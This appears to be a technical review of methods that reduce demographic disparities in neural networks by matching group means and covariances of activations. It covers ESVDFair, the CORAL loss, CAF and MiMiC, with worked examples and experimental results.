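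The loosest setting, a covariance budget of 1/5, lowered the KS distance by 0.099 from the original network's, about 70% of the total reduction, and raised the error by 0.012, about a third of the total increase. Tightening the budget further reduced the KS distance much less for each unit of added error. Equalising the means may account for most of the improvement, or even a mild reduction in the covariance gap may be enough to capture most of its benefit. A run without the covariance step would have distinguished these explanations, but Zuo and colleagues do not report one.

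On Law School, the barycenter method was more accurate than ESVDFair at equal fairness, even with guessed group labels. With a covariance budget of 1/10, ESVDFair reached the same KS distance, 0.267, but its error was 0.070, compared with 0.061 for the barycenter method.

Zuo and colleagues also varied the mean budget from 1/1.5 to 1/50 of the original sum, with the covariance budget fixed at 1/150. Smaller budgets again gave a lower KS distance and a higher error.

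### Why a disparity remains

After editing, a threshold on Law School could still produce a selection-rate gap of about 24 percentage points. This gap has at least three possible causes. The budgets narrow the gaps in mean and covariance but are not small enough to close them. Refitting the last layer may restore some of the difference that the edit removed. And because the edited layer follows a ReLU, its inputs are not normally distributed, so even equal means and covariances would not guarantee parity.

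The Law School activations are likely to be especially far from normal, because two of the network's four input features, sex and bar passage, take only two values. They divide the students into four categories, which may form clusters like those described earlier, where decisions can differ widely despite equal moments.

Zuo and colleagues do not report how large the mean and covariance gaps were after the edit, so these causes cannot be separated. Measuring both gaps before and after refitting, relative to the overall size of the activations, would show whether the edit had equalised the moments. They also do not report results for an unedited network whose last layer was trained for the same extra 50 epochs, which would show how much of the change in error and KS distance comes from the extra training alone.

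### Related work since 2025

No replication or direct extension of ESVDFair appears to have been published by late 2026. Several newer methods also edit trained weights to reduce group differences, but none equalises the groups' covariances. *FairLRF* (2025) simplifies a weight matrix with an SVD and drops individual weights according to their estimated effect on fairness. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) uses no group statistics. It keeps only the largest singular values of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix of a language model, and tests the result without further training.

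*Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ESVDFair because it uses a second moment. It prunes language models by setting some of their weights to zero, so that they take less computation to run. The method feeds the model pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a stereotype about women and the same sentence about men. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and ΔX the matrix of differences between the paired inputs at that layer. Ordinary pruning is designed to preserve the layer's outputs. Debias-SparseGPT adds a penalty for changing WΔX, so the choice of which weights to remove also depends on the matrix ΔXΔXᵀ.

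That matrix is an uncentred second moment of paired differences, summed over the pairs, not a difference between two group covariances. The aims also differ, since the penalty keeps the original model's group difference from changing, whatever its size, while ESVDFair tries to reduce it.

One of the tests used UnQover, a set of questions that invite a stereotyped guess when the right answer is that the text does not give enough information. Qwen-2.5-7B gave this answer 73.2% of the time before pruning. With a quarter of the weights removed, it did so 70.6% of the time after ordinary pruning and 74.4% with the new penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 30.1% before pruning, 35.6% after ordinary pruning and 60.5% with the penalty. The penalty is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour. That aim does not explain why the Llama model scored twice as high with the penalty as it did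 before pruning. Its results on BBQ, a similar test, were closer to what was expected, at 76.4% before pruning, 67.1% after ordinary pruning and 70.7% with the penalty.

Work on fair regression has also moved towards weaker goals than full parity, partly because full parity reduces accuracy. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) uses optimal transport to equalise only the tails of the groups' distributions, for applications where the fairness concern is in the tails. Petrulionyte and colleagues' method, which targets only average predictions, also handles continuous attributes such as age. ESVDFair handles only two groups because it uses the difference between two covariance matrices and the difference between two mean vectors.

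## A covariance penalty during training

ESVDFair edits a finished network. Developers can instead train a network to produce similar covariances across groups by adding a penalty to the training loss for differences between them. Training can then adjust every layer up to the penalised one, whereas ESVDFair only shrinks parts of one layer's output. Computing the penalty requires group labels during training, but the finished network runs without them.

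### The CORAL loss

The best-known penalty of this kind is the CORAL ("correlation alignment") loss, which Sun and Saenko developed for domain adaptation. Domain adaptation means making a model accurate on data from one source, or domain, when the only labelled examples come from another. For example, a developer might have labelled product photographs from Amazon but want the model to recognise the same kinds of object in unlabelled webcam pictures.

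For a layer with d units whose covariances in the two domains are C₁ and C₂, the loss is

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

which is the squared Frobenius distance divided by 4d². Training then minimises

classification loss + λ × CORAL loss,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty covers several layers, each layer adds its own term.

The CORAL loss cannot work alone, because a network could reduce it to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which would make classification impossible. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the classification and CORAL losses were about equal at the end of training.

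The gradient shows how the penalty acts. For a layer with one unit, let v₁ and v₂ be the variances in the two domains, and let the first domain have n₁ examples with mean μ₁. The derivative of the loss with respect to one example's activation h in the first domain is

(h − μ₁)(v₁ − v₂)/(n₁ − 1).

Gradient descent therefore pulls activations towards their mean in the domain with the larger variance and pushes them away from their mean in the other. These pulls and pushes sum to zero within each domain, so the loss does not directly shift the means. The means can still shift because all the activations depend on the same weights.

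Sun and Saenko tested the penalty on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, which were Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Across the six ways of choosing one labelled and one unlabelled source, accuracy on the unlabelled source averaged 72.1% with the penalty, compared with 70.1% for the same kind of network without adaptation. With Amazon as the labelled source and the webcam as the unlabelled one, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.4%. In that test, the distance between the two sources' covariances grew to be at least 100 times as large without the penalty as with it.

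*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) also describes an older, linear version of CORAL, which transforms the labelled domain's features to match the covariance of the unlabelled domain, then trains a classifier on them. A fairness method built this way would need each person's group to make a decision, as would the separate affine maps described earlier.

### Treating groups as domains

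To use the CORAL loss for fairness, developers treat demographic groups as the domains. Unlike in unsupervised domain adaptation, both groups usually have labels, so the classification loss covers everyone and can conflict with the CORAL loss when base rates differ. In the earlier example of two tight clusters, base rates of 50% and 20% give variances of 0.25 and 0.16, and removing that difference means changing some predictions or moving the clusters.

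The original loss also leaves out the means. DomainBed, a widely used framework for testing models on unfamiliar domains, has a version that adds the difference in mean activations. According to *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which uses it to train models on intensive-care data, this version also compares every pair of domains and drops the factor 1/(4d²). Including the means makes it closer to full moment matching than the original.

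*Test-time Correlation Alignment* (You, Lu and Huang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to match means as well as covariances in domain adaptation. It bounds a model's error on the second domain by a sum that includes a multiple of √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖²), so a gap in means can keep the bound high even when the covariances match. Matching the covariances alone is not enough for statistical parity either.

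Dropping the scaling factor of 1/(4d²) makes the penalty stronger for the same λ. For a layer of 256 units, 4d² is 262,144, so λ = 1 without the factor is as strong as λ = 262,144 with it. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

The penalty can apply to any layer. Sun and Saenko apply it to the last layer's 31 class scores, while *Joint Domain Alignment and Discriminative Feature Learning for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) applies it to a hidden "bottleneck" layer. The choice matters for fairness because matched moments in a hidden layer still help if someone retrains the last layer, whereas a penalty on the output constrains only that output.

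### CAF, a penalty on the output

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Making Fair Classification via Correlation Alignment*, use the CORAL loss for fairness in a method called CAF. They apply the loss to the network's two output probabilities, for "no" and "yes", but not to its hidden activations. Covariance matching at the output gives no guarantee about the hidden representation.

The network has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. Yang and colleagues trained it on four datasets:

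| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Loan repayment | Age 30 or under, over 30 |
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| MEPS (a US medical survey) | 15,730 | Frequent use of health services | Race |
| Law School | 18,692 | Passing the bar exam | Sex |

They compared CAF with an ordinary network, with the adversarial methods Laftr and Cfair, and with CORR, which penalises the correlation between predictions and group membership among people whose true label is negative. They measured accuracy, the selection-rate gap, the false-positive-rate gap, and the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

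Most of the results appear only in charts. Yang and colleagues report that CAF reduced all three gaps on all four datasets, while every other method failed to reduce at least one gap on at least one dataset. CORR reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also improved fairness little and sometimes increased the gaps on MEPS. Cfair lost the most accuracy. When the penalty averaged the differences for sex and race, CAF reduced the gaps for both at once.

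The main charts average each method's results over a range of λ, which weakens the comparison. A different range would give different averages, and the same λ does not make different penalties equally strong. The charts that plot accuracy against fairness are more informative. In them, CAF's results cluster near high accuracy and small gaps, while the other methods' results are more scattered.

The largest numerical improvement comes from combining CAF with Laftr on MEPS. Averaged over 100 values of λ between 0.1 and 100, the combination lowered the selection-rate gap by 94.4%, the false-positive-rate gap by 95.5%, and accuracy by 6.3%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the accuracy of a constant prediction for comparison. A network that gave everyone the same answer would reduce every gap by 100%, and its accuracy could be high if most people belonged to one class.

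As λ grew, CAF's gaps approached zero, but Yang and colleagues found that perfect fairness could come from a network that assigned everyone to the majority class. They therefore advise against a very large λ.

### What CAF's penalty measures

The two output probabilities add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has only one free number. If the probability of "yes" has variance v in a group, the probability of "no" also has variance v, and the covariance between them is −v. When the groups' variances are v₁ and v₂, each of the four entries differs by v₁ − v₂ in size, and the penalty is

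4(v₁ − v₂)².

The penalty does not measure differences between the group means. CAF's algorithm calculates the means and subtracts them before computing the penalty, and a comment in the algorithm describes this step as aligning the first-order statistics. But the subtraction affects only the penalty, so the network's predictions keep whatever difference in means they had.

Suppose the "yes" probability is 0.6 for half of the first group and 0.8 for the rest, and 0.2 for half of the second group and 0.4 for the rest. The means are 0.7 and 0.3, but the variance is 0.01 in both groups, so the penalty is zero. A cutoff of 0.5 still selects everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

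CAF can still work because classifiers often become confident. For any probability p with mean m, the variance is exactly

m(1 − m) − average of p(1 − p).

When nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the last term is small and the variance is about m(1 − m). The penalty then depends on the means after all, and it is approximately

4(m₁ − m₂)²(1 − m₁ − m₂)².

The penalty is zero if the two groups' means are equal or add up to 1. Confident predictions with selection rates of 20% in one group and 80% in the other would therefore have a penalty of zero. If fewer than half of each group receive a "yes", as is plausible when predicting high incomes or frequent medical care, the means cannot add up to 1, so the penalty is zero only if they are equal.

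In this regime, CAF resembles the penalty that Lohaus and colleagues used, the squared difference in average predicted probabilities, multiplied by 4(1 − m₁ − m₂)². Because of that factor, CAF penalises the same gap differently at different selection rates. The penalty for a 20-point gap is 0.0576 when the rates are 30% and 10%, but only 0.0016 when they are 55% and 35%. Penalising the difference in means directly would avoid both this variation and the false solution. CAF's experiments include no such baseline, so they cannot show whether matching variances offers any advantage.

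A network can also satisfy the penalty by becoming less confident about one group. Suppose it selects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, with every probability close to 0 or 1. The variances of these probabilities are about 0.21 and 0.09. If the first group's probabilities move to 0.85 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no", their variance also falls to about 0.09. The penalty almost vanishes, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects the same people as before. The classification loss discourages this because it is lower when correct predictions are confident, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two losses.

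### Hidden activations and demographic groups

No published experiment appears to report selection rates after applying the CORAL loss to hidden activations with people's own demographic groups as the domains. The closest test is part of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that measures how well models perform on data unlike their training data.

The test uses CivilComments, a collection of 450,000 online comments. Crowdworkers labelled each comment as toxic or not and marked whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The groups therefore depend on who is mentioned in a comment, not who wrote it. Each identity gives two groups, its toxic and its non-toxic comments, and the main measure, worst-group accuracy, is the lowest accuracy across all 16.

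*WILDS* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and penalised differences between domains in the means and covariances of its last hidden layer. An earlier model, which balanced the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, was less accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people than on any other non-toxic group. *WILDS* therefore used four domains, one for each combination of toxicity and whether a comment mentions Black people, and drew equally from them during training.

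| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Equal sampling of the four domains | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Equal sampling of the four domains, with the CORAL penalty | 88.7% | 65.6% |

The penalised model's large gain over ordinary training comes entirely from equal sampling. Adding the penalty to the same sampling scheme lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Models trained with the four domains, including the CORAL model, did slightly better on comments that mention Black people and worse on some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

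This is weak evidence against covariance matching, because the penalty had little influence on training. The best penalty weight found in the search was the lowest one tested. The choice of domains may be one reason. If the penalty compared every pair of domains, as DomainBed's version does, four of the six pairs compared toxic comments with non-toxic ones, and making those activations alike works against the task. The reported accuracies are also for groups of comments with the same label, so they do not measure statistical parity.

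Later benchmarks add little. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives the same CORAL figures for CivilComments. It also reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% for CORAL on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, but there the network predicts gender and the domains are two hair colours. The penalty therefore matched activations across hair colours, and the result does not show whether matching men's activations to women's would help.

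*Change is Hard* (2023) lists CORAL among the 20 algorithms in its benchmark, but its per-dataset results for methods given group labels during training have no row for CORAL. Those results support the explanation based on sampling, since resampling alone raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 63.7% to 73.3%.

### Estimating covariance from small groups

Networks usually train on small batches, and the penalty compares only the people in the current batch. Its covariance estimates are therefore poor when the layer is wide or a group is small. For example, a batch of 128 people contains only about 13 members of a minority that makes up a tenth of the data, far too few to estimate the 32,896 distinct entries in the covariance matrix of a 256-unit layer like the one that ESVDFair edited.

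A covariance matrix estimated from 13 people has rank at most 12, because their deviations from their own mean add up to zero. In a layer with 256 units, the estimate therefore has zero variance in at least 244 perpendicular directions, even if the group really varies in all of them.

Suppose the 256 activations are independent and normal with variance 1 in both groups, so the true distance is zero. For normal activations with covariance Σ, the expected squared error of an estimate from n people is

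[(tr Σ)² + tr(Σ²)]/(n − 1).

This is about 5,480 for the 13 minority members and 580 for the other 115 people, so the squared distance between the two estimates averages about 6,060. If one group's standard deviations were 10% larger, the true squared distance would be only about 11. Even if the groups were equal in size, each would need about 11,700 people in the batch for the average noise to fall to that level.

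Averaging over many batches does not remove this problem. The estimated covariances are right on average, but the penalty squares their difference, so the expected penalty is the true squared distance plus both error terms. Training can lower these terms by making activations vary less. The smaller group's term is weighted more heavily because its n is smaller, so the penalty tends to reduce the variance of the minority's activations more than the majority's. In this example, if the majority's variance stays at 1, the expected penalty is lowest when the minority's variance is about 0.045, far from the equal covariances the penalty is meant to produce.

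The classification loss counteracts such compression, and the effect is weaker when activations vary mainly along a few directions, as they often do. It can still be substantial in wide layers. In the CivilComments test, DistilBERT's hidden layer had 768 units, so each covariance matrix had 295,296 distinct entries. But each batch of 16 had only about four comments per domain, so the estimated covariances typically had a rank of about 3.

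Drawing equal numbers from each group gives both error terms the same weight, which removes the extra pressure on the minority but not the noise. Penalising fewer numbers also helps. Sun and Saenko's 31 scores have only 496 distinct covariance entries, and CAF needs one variance per group. If the output is normally distributed, a variance estimated from 13 people has a standard error of about 41%, which is imprecise but usable over many batches.

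Another remedy is to split each group's members in the batch into two halves and calculate the difference between the groups' covariances in each half. The sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two difference matrices is an unbiased estimate of the true squared distance, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Individual estimates would still be noisy and sometimes negative, but the penalty would no longer reward compressing the smaller group.

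## Mapping one group's language-model representations onto another's

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) compares a map that equalises only the group means of language-model activations with one, called MiMiC, that also equalises the group covariances. This separates the effect of matching covariances from the effect of matching means, which neither the ESVDFair experiments nor the tests of the CORAL loss do.

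### Predicting professions from biographies

The main experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues passed each biography through BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, without changing the models' weights, and kept one vector of last-layer activations from each model. They used PCA to compress each Llama 2 vector to 768 numbers.

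They then trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, to predict gender from these vectors. It was 96.8% accurate on held-out biographies. They applied the map to every vector the network classified as male and left the others unchanged. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict profession from the resulting vectors.

The mean-only map adds the difference between the two group means to every vector classed as male. MiMiC uses the affine map described earlier, with the women's mean and covariance as the target. Moving one group the whole way changes the activations more than moving both groups to a shared target. In the earlier example with means 2 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 3, mapping the first group onto the second moves people by an average squared distance of 4 across both groups, compared with 2 if both groups move halfway. Preliminary runs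 suggested that mapping women onto men instead would make little difference.

Singh and colleagues measured the true-positive-rate gap between men and women in each of 28 professions, then took the root mean square of the gaps. This gives extra weight to large gaps but does not weight professions by how many people they have.

| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama 2 gap | Llama 2 accuracy |
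|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance (MiMiC) | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Compared with matching the mean alone, matching the covariance as well lowered the gap by a further 34% for BERT, 26% for GPT-2 and 39% for Llama 2, and reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Matching the mean alone had barely reduced the gap for BERT and Llama 2.

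*LEACE* also equalises the group means, but it applies one map to everyone and so needs no prediction of gender. Its gaps were within 0.006 of those for mean matching, so a separate map for men seems to bring no advantage when only the means matter.

The lower accuracy does not explain MiMiC's smaller gaps. Singh and colleagues also tested a 2023 method by Xian, Yin and Zhao that adjusts a classifier's predictions after training. On BERT, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and reduced the gap only to 0.146. On GPT-2, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and reduced the gap to 0.112. It did not converge on Llama 2.

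### Limits of the biography result

A true-positive-rate gap does not measure statistical parity. If 10% of the women and 1% of the men in a dataset are nurses, a classifier that makes no errors has a gap of zero, yet it assigns women to nursing at ten times the rate of men. Singh and colleagues do not report how the predicted professions differ between men and women, so their results do not show whether MiMiC brings a classifier closer to parity.

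*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a parity measure on the same dataset, but without moment matching. It prompts 16 open language models to name each person's profession and reports the total variation distance between the predictions for men and for women, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people assigned to any set of professions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was right 47.1% of the time, the distance was 28.3 percentage points. Calculating this distance for MiMiC's predictions would test parity directly.

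Equalising the group means can also create differences between people with the same outcome when base rates differ. Here the shift moves every man's vector towards the professions more common among women, which could make a male surgeon's vector look less like a surgeon's. This may be one reason mean matching did so little for BERT and Llama 2. Squaring removes the sign of each profession's gap, so the root-mean-square gap cannot show whether some gaps reversed.

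The gaps also remained well above zero, between 0.070 and 0.093, although sampling noise probably accounts for part of that. If a profession had 500 women and 50 men in the test data, and the classifier's true-positive rate were really 70% for both, the measured gap would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. This noise affects every method in the table, which has no error bars, but the advantage of matching covariances is fairly large and appears for all three models.

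The profession classifier was also linear. A deeper one trained on the same edited vectors could use differences that MiMiC leaves in place, so its gaps might be larger.

MiMiC also depends on the predicted gender, so wrong predictions leave the moments of the true groups only approximately equal. Because the system edits only the vectors it classifies as male, Lohaus and colleagues' legal objection to inferring a person's group could apply to it as well.

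### Do people's neighbours still share their gender?

Activations can cluster by gender even when no linear predictor of gender beats a constant guess. Singh and colleagues checked for such clustering by finding the vectors closest in direction to each of 1,000 random biographies. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, while mean matching left more clustering.

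They treat 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies are of men. The exact level is slightly lower, about 50%, because a random neighbour shares a man's gender 52% of the time and a woman's 48% of the time. MiMiC therefore removed nearly all of the clustering at this scale.

A theorem in the paper partly explains the result. If two people are drawn independently from groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the average squared distance between their vectors is

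‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂).

The average squared distance between two people from the same group is 2 tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the group's total variance, the sum of the diagonal entries of its covariance matrix. Once the means and covariances match, the average between groups is the same, so people are on average no closer to members of their own group than to members of the other. The covariances affect these averages only through the total variance. The theorem would therefore also hold after shifting one group to match the other's mean and multiplying all its deviations from the mean by a single number to match the other's total variance.

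Average distances are a poor guide to nearest neighbours. In the earlier example of two tight clusters, rescaling put group A's members at +1 and −1 and group B's at +2 and −0.5. The average squared distance is then 2 both within and between the groups, yet everyone's nearest neighbours belong to their own group. The neighbour test is therefore separate evidence that the real activations were not arranged as in this example.

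### Tweets in two dialects

Matching covariances did not help in a second experiment, on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, as labeled by its emojis. Singh and colleagues built ten datasets, each split equally between the dialects and between positive and negative tweets. Across these, they raised the share of African-American English tweets that were positive from 50% to 95%, which lowered the share for Standard American English from 50% to 5%. They then mapped Llama 2's activations for the Standard American English tweets onto those for the African-American English tweets.

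The table gives four of the ten datasets. The gap is again the root-mean-square true-positive-rate gap, here over the two classes.

| Positive share of African-American English tweets | Gap, no edit | Gap, mean | Gap, mean and covariance | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
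| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Across all ten datasets, the gap averaged 0.116 without an edit, 0.034 after matching the mean, and 0.042 after matching both the mean and the covariance. Matching both gave the smaller gap in only three datasets and never gave higher accuracy. The differences between the two maps are at most 0.02 and may be noise, but there is no sign that matching the covariance helps.

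Singh and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as moderate, which understates it. The figures above come from the paper's appendix, where accuracy falls by 26 points in the most skewed dataset. (The main text gives different accuracies for the same experiment, including 63.5% after the edit in that dataset.)

Statistical parity would make some of this loss unavoidable. Without an edit, accuracy rises as the dialects' base rates diverge, which suggests that the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets. If so, the base rates in the last row are 95% and 5%. Under parity, the two groups' error rates would total at least 90%, so accuracy could not exceed 55%.

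The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the selection-rate gap, which is the difference between the dialects in the share of positive predictions. At an accuracy of 64.7%, the two error rates add up to about 71%, so the gap must be at least 90 − 71 = 19 percentage points. If that assumption about the test data holds, matching the mean and covariance left the classifier far from parity, even though its true-positive-rate gap was under 9 points.

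### Why covariance might matter in one experiment only

The choice of language model cannot be the whole explanation, because both experiments include Llama 2. One possible cause is the number of classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a classifier with many classes can reveal group membership even when no linear predictor can detect it.

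In a version of their example, half of one group lies near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1), while the other group is split evenly between points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so no linear predictor of the group has a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. But a four-class classifier can give each cluster its own label, which reveals the group.

Matching covariances removes this difference. The two coordinates are positively correlated in the first group and negatively correlated in the second. If points scatter slightly at random around each corner, MiMiC squeezes the first group along one diagonal and stretches it along the other until most of its members lie in the second group's two corners. Each of the four labels then has nearly the same share in both groups.

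Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on BERT vectors of the same biographies, after an edit designed to block linear prediction of gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels could still recover almost all the information about gender, but the researchers had trained them specifically to reveal it, so a real profession classifier might leak much less. Ordinary classifiers for 15 random pairs of professions leaked little information about gender.

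They also prove that if the groups are equal in size and no linear classifier guesses the group with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the selection-rate gap of a linear two-class classifier is at most 2ε. Equal means alone do not guarantee this limit on accuracy, as the earlier example of two normal groups with different standard deviations shows. Mean matching can therefore still leave a gap in two-class tasks, but differences in covariance have fewer ways to affect predictions than in tasks with more classes.

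The design of the tweet datasets is another possible cause. Suppose a share p of a group's tweets are positive, and d is the difference between the average vectors of positive and negative tweets. The mix of classes then adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to the group's covariance. The positive shares in the two dialects are always p and 1 − p, so this term is the same for both if d is. In that case, the skew that Singh and colleagues introduced changes the means but creates no difference in covariance for MiMiC to correct. In the biographies, men and women have different mixes of 28 professions, which can make their covariances differ as well as their means.

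Running MiMiC on pairs of professions would help separate these explanations. If its advantage over mean matching disappeared even for pairs with very different numbers of men and women, the number of classes would be the more likely cause.

### The cost of changing the covariance

Singh and colleagues also used both maps to make GPT-2 Large generate less toxic text, with toxic and non-toxic comments as the two groups. At each word, they edited the last hidden layer only if its activations were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The share of continuations that an automated scorer classed as toxic fell from 25% to 16% with mean matching and to 9% with MiMiC.

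When the researchers applied the maps to every activation vector, MiMiC reduced the toxic share to 3%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.6 to 54.0. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Mean matching raised it only to 23.7. A covariance map can therefore do much more damage than a mean shift when applied to text it was not meant to change. The biography classifier lost little accuracy, perhaps because its task is narrower.

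### What the map changes in a text

Activation vectors are hard to interpret, so in *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) turned edited vectors back into text. They applied MiMiC to biographies encoded by GTR-base, a text-embedding model, and trained a second model to reconstruct a biography from its vector. After men's representations were mapped onto women's, human annotators read 86% of the men's biographies as about women, up from 10%. After the reverse mapping, they read 82% of the women's biographies as about men, up from 3%.

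The map changed more than names and pronouns. In one example, it turned the biography of a male lawyer in Florida into that of a "Ms." who practised several kinds of law, including family law, which the original did not mention. Avitan and colleagues also found that when the map turned women's biographies into men's, the new texts tended to include words associated with professional life. MiMiC copies the target group's averages and correlations, including those that reflect stereotypes or a different mix of jobs. Even so, adding the rewritten biographies to the training data reduced gender bias in a profession classifier.

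### Tests since 2024

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test, using the same Llama 2 vectors, which Singh and colleagues supplied. It compares MiMiC and LEACE with a map to the nearest "ideal" distribution, on which the most accurate classifier is also fair. This map does not make the groups' moments equal.

For one normally distributed activation and two classes, a distribution is ideal for equal true-positive rates if three things are the same in both groups: the distance between the class means relative to the spread, the ratio of the classes' standard deviations, and the base rate. For example, one group could have class means of 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, and the other could have class means of 3 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the base rates are equal, the best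 classifier has the same true-positive rate in both groups, although their means and variances differ. This classifier needs each person's group as an input, because no single threshold is best for both groups.

Sharma and colleagues report that their map reduced the gap in every profession, and often matched or beat MiMiC and LEACE. All the methods had accuracies between 77% and 79%. The gaps appear only in charts without error bars, so the size of any advantage over MiMiC is uncertain. The method uses only the variance of each activation, ignoring covariances between activations, and fits a separate map for each combination of profession and gender. This makes it harder to use in practice than MiMiC, because a new biography's profession is unknown until the classifier predicts it.

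No published study appears to have tested whether a full mean-and-covariance map reduces demographic bias in a language model newer than Llama 2. *MANCE* removed two directions of covariance difference from newer models, but it measured how well a probe could recover gender, not whether the models treated men and women differently. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) apply MiMiC while a model generates text, but to study how the text would change if its subject's gender were different. The second paper also used GPT-2 XL, which is older than Llama 2.

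Newer models still show the kind of bias that MiMiC reduced. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 to name professions on a smaller version of Bias in Bios and found a root-mean-square true-positive-rate gap of 28.5 points. The gap for Llama 2 before editing was half that, at 14.3 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Llama 2 figure came from a trained classifier. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details to simulated hiring decisions, such as a description of the company's culture, brought back race and gender differences of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests.

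That study's remedy sets each activation vector's component along a race or gender direction to a fixed value. This equalises the mean and variance along that direction but leaves covariance differences in other directions. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) likewise control the covariance between activations and a concept label, which depends only on the group means. They argue that matching group covariances suits tasks where each group's mean and covariance fully describe the desired change, and that replacing one concept with another calls for a more limited edit.

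Full covariance maps have continued to develop outside fairness. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses one to reduce hallucinated objects in models that describe images, and addresses the problem of estimating covariances from limited data. Before computing the map, it replaces each estimated covariance Σ with

(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr(Σ)/k)I + εI,

where k is the number of dimensions, ρ lies between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. At ρ = 0 this is almost the full covariance map. At ρ = 1 the map only shifts the activations and scales them all by one factor. A fairness method could use intermediate values when one group is small, at the price of matching the covariances less exactly.

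## Matching two moments compared with matching the whole distribution

Matching the whole distribution of activations across groups guarantees statistical parity, while matching only means and covariances does so in special cases. On real data, methods that try to match the whole distribution have often kept more accuracy for the same selection-rate gap, but at least part of that advantage comes from better optimisation. The two approaches are easiest to compare on linear representations, which are computed by a single matrix, so differences in network training cannot affect the results.

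### Fair PCA

PCA compresses data by keeping only the directions of greatest variance. Fair PCA also requires the projected data to have the same distribution in both groups. In 2019, Olfat and Aswani proposed a version called FPCA that constrains the group means and covariances.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* that FPCA is meant to keep the KS distance between the groups small for every weighted sum of the projected features. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the features are normally distributed in each group, equal means and covariances make the divergence zero. The constraints are therefore Vᵀf = 0 and VᵀQV = 0, where the columns of V are the chosen directions, f is the difference between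 the group means and Q is the difference between the group covariances.

Lee and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show what happens when the data are not normally distributed. It has two groups of 150 people and three features. The first group is normal with mean 0 and a covariance matrix that has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Half of the second group is centered on (1, 1, 1) and half on (−1, −1, −1), with each feature varying independently around those points with variance 0.1. Both groups have the same mean and covariance, so every projection satisfies FPCA's constraints, apart from sampling noise. When FPCA reduced the data to two dimensions, the second group's clusters remained as visible as after ordinary PCA.

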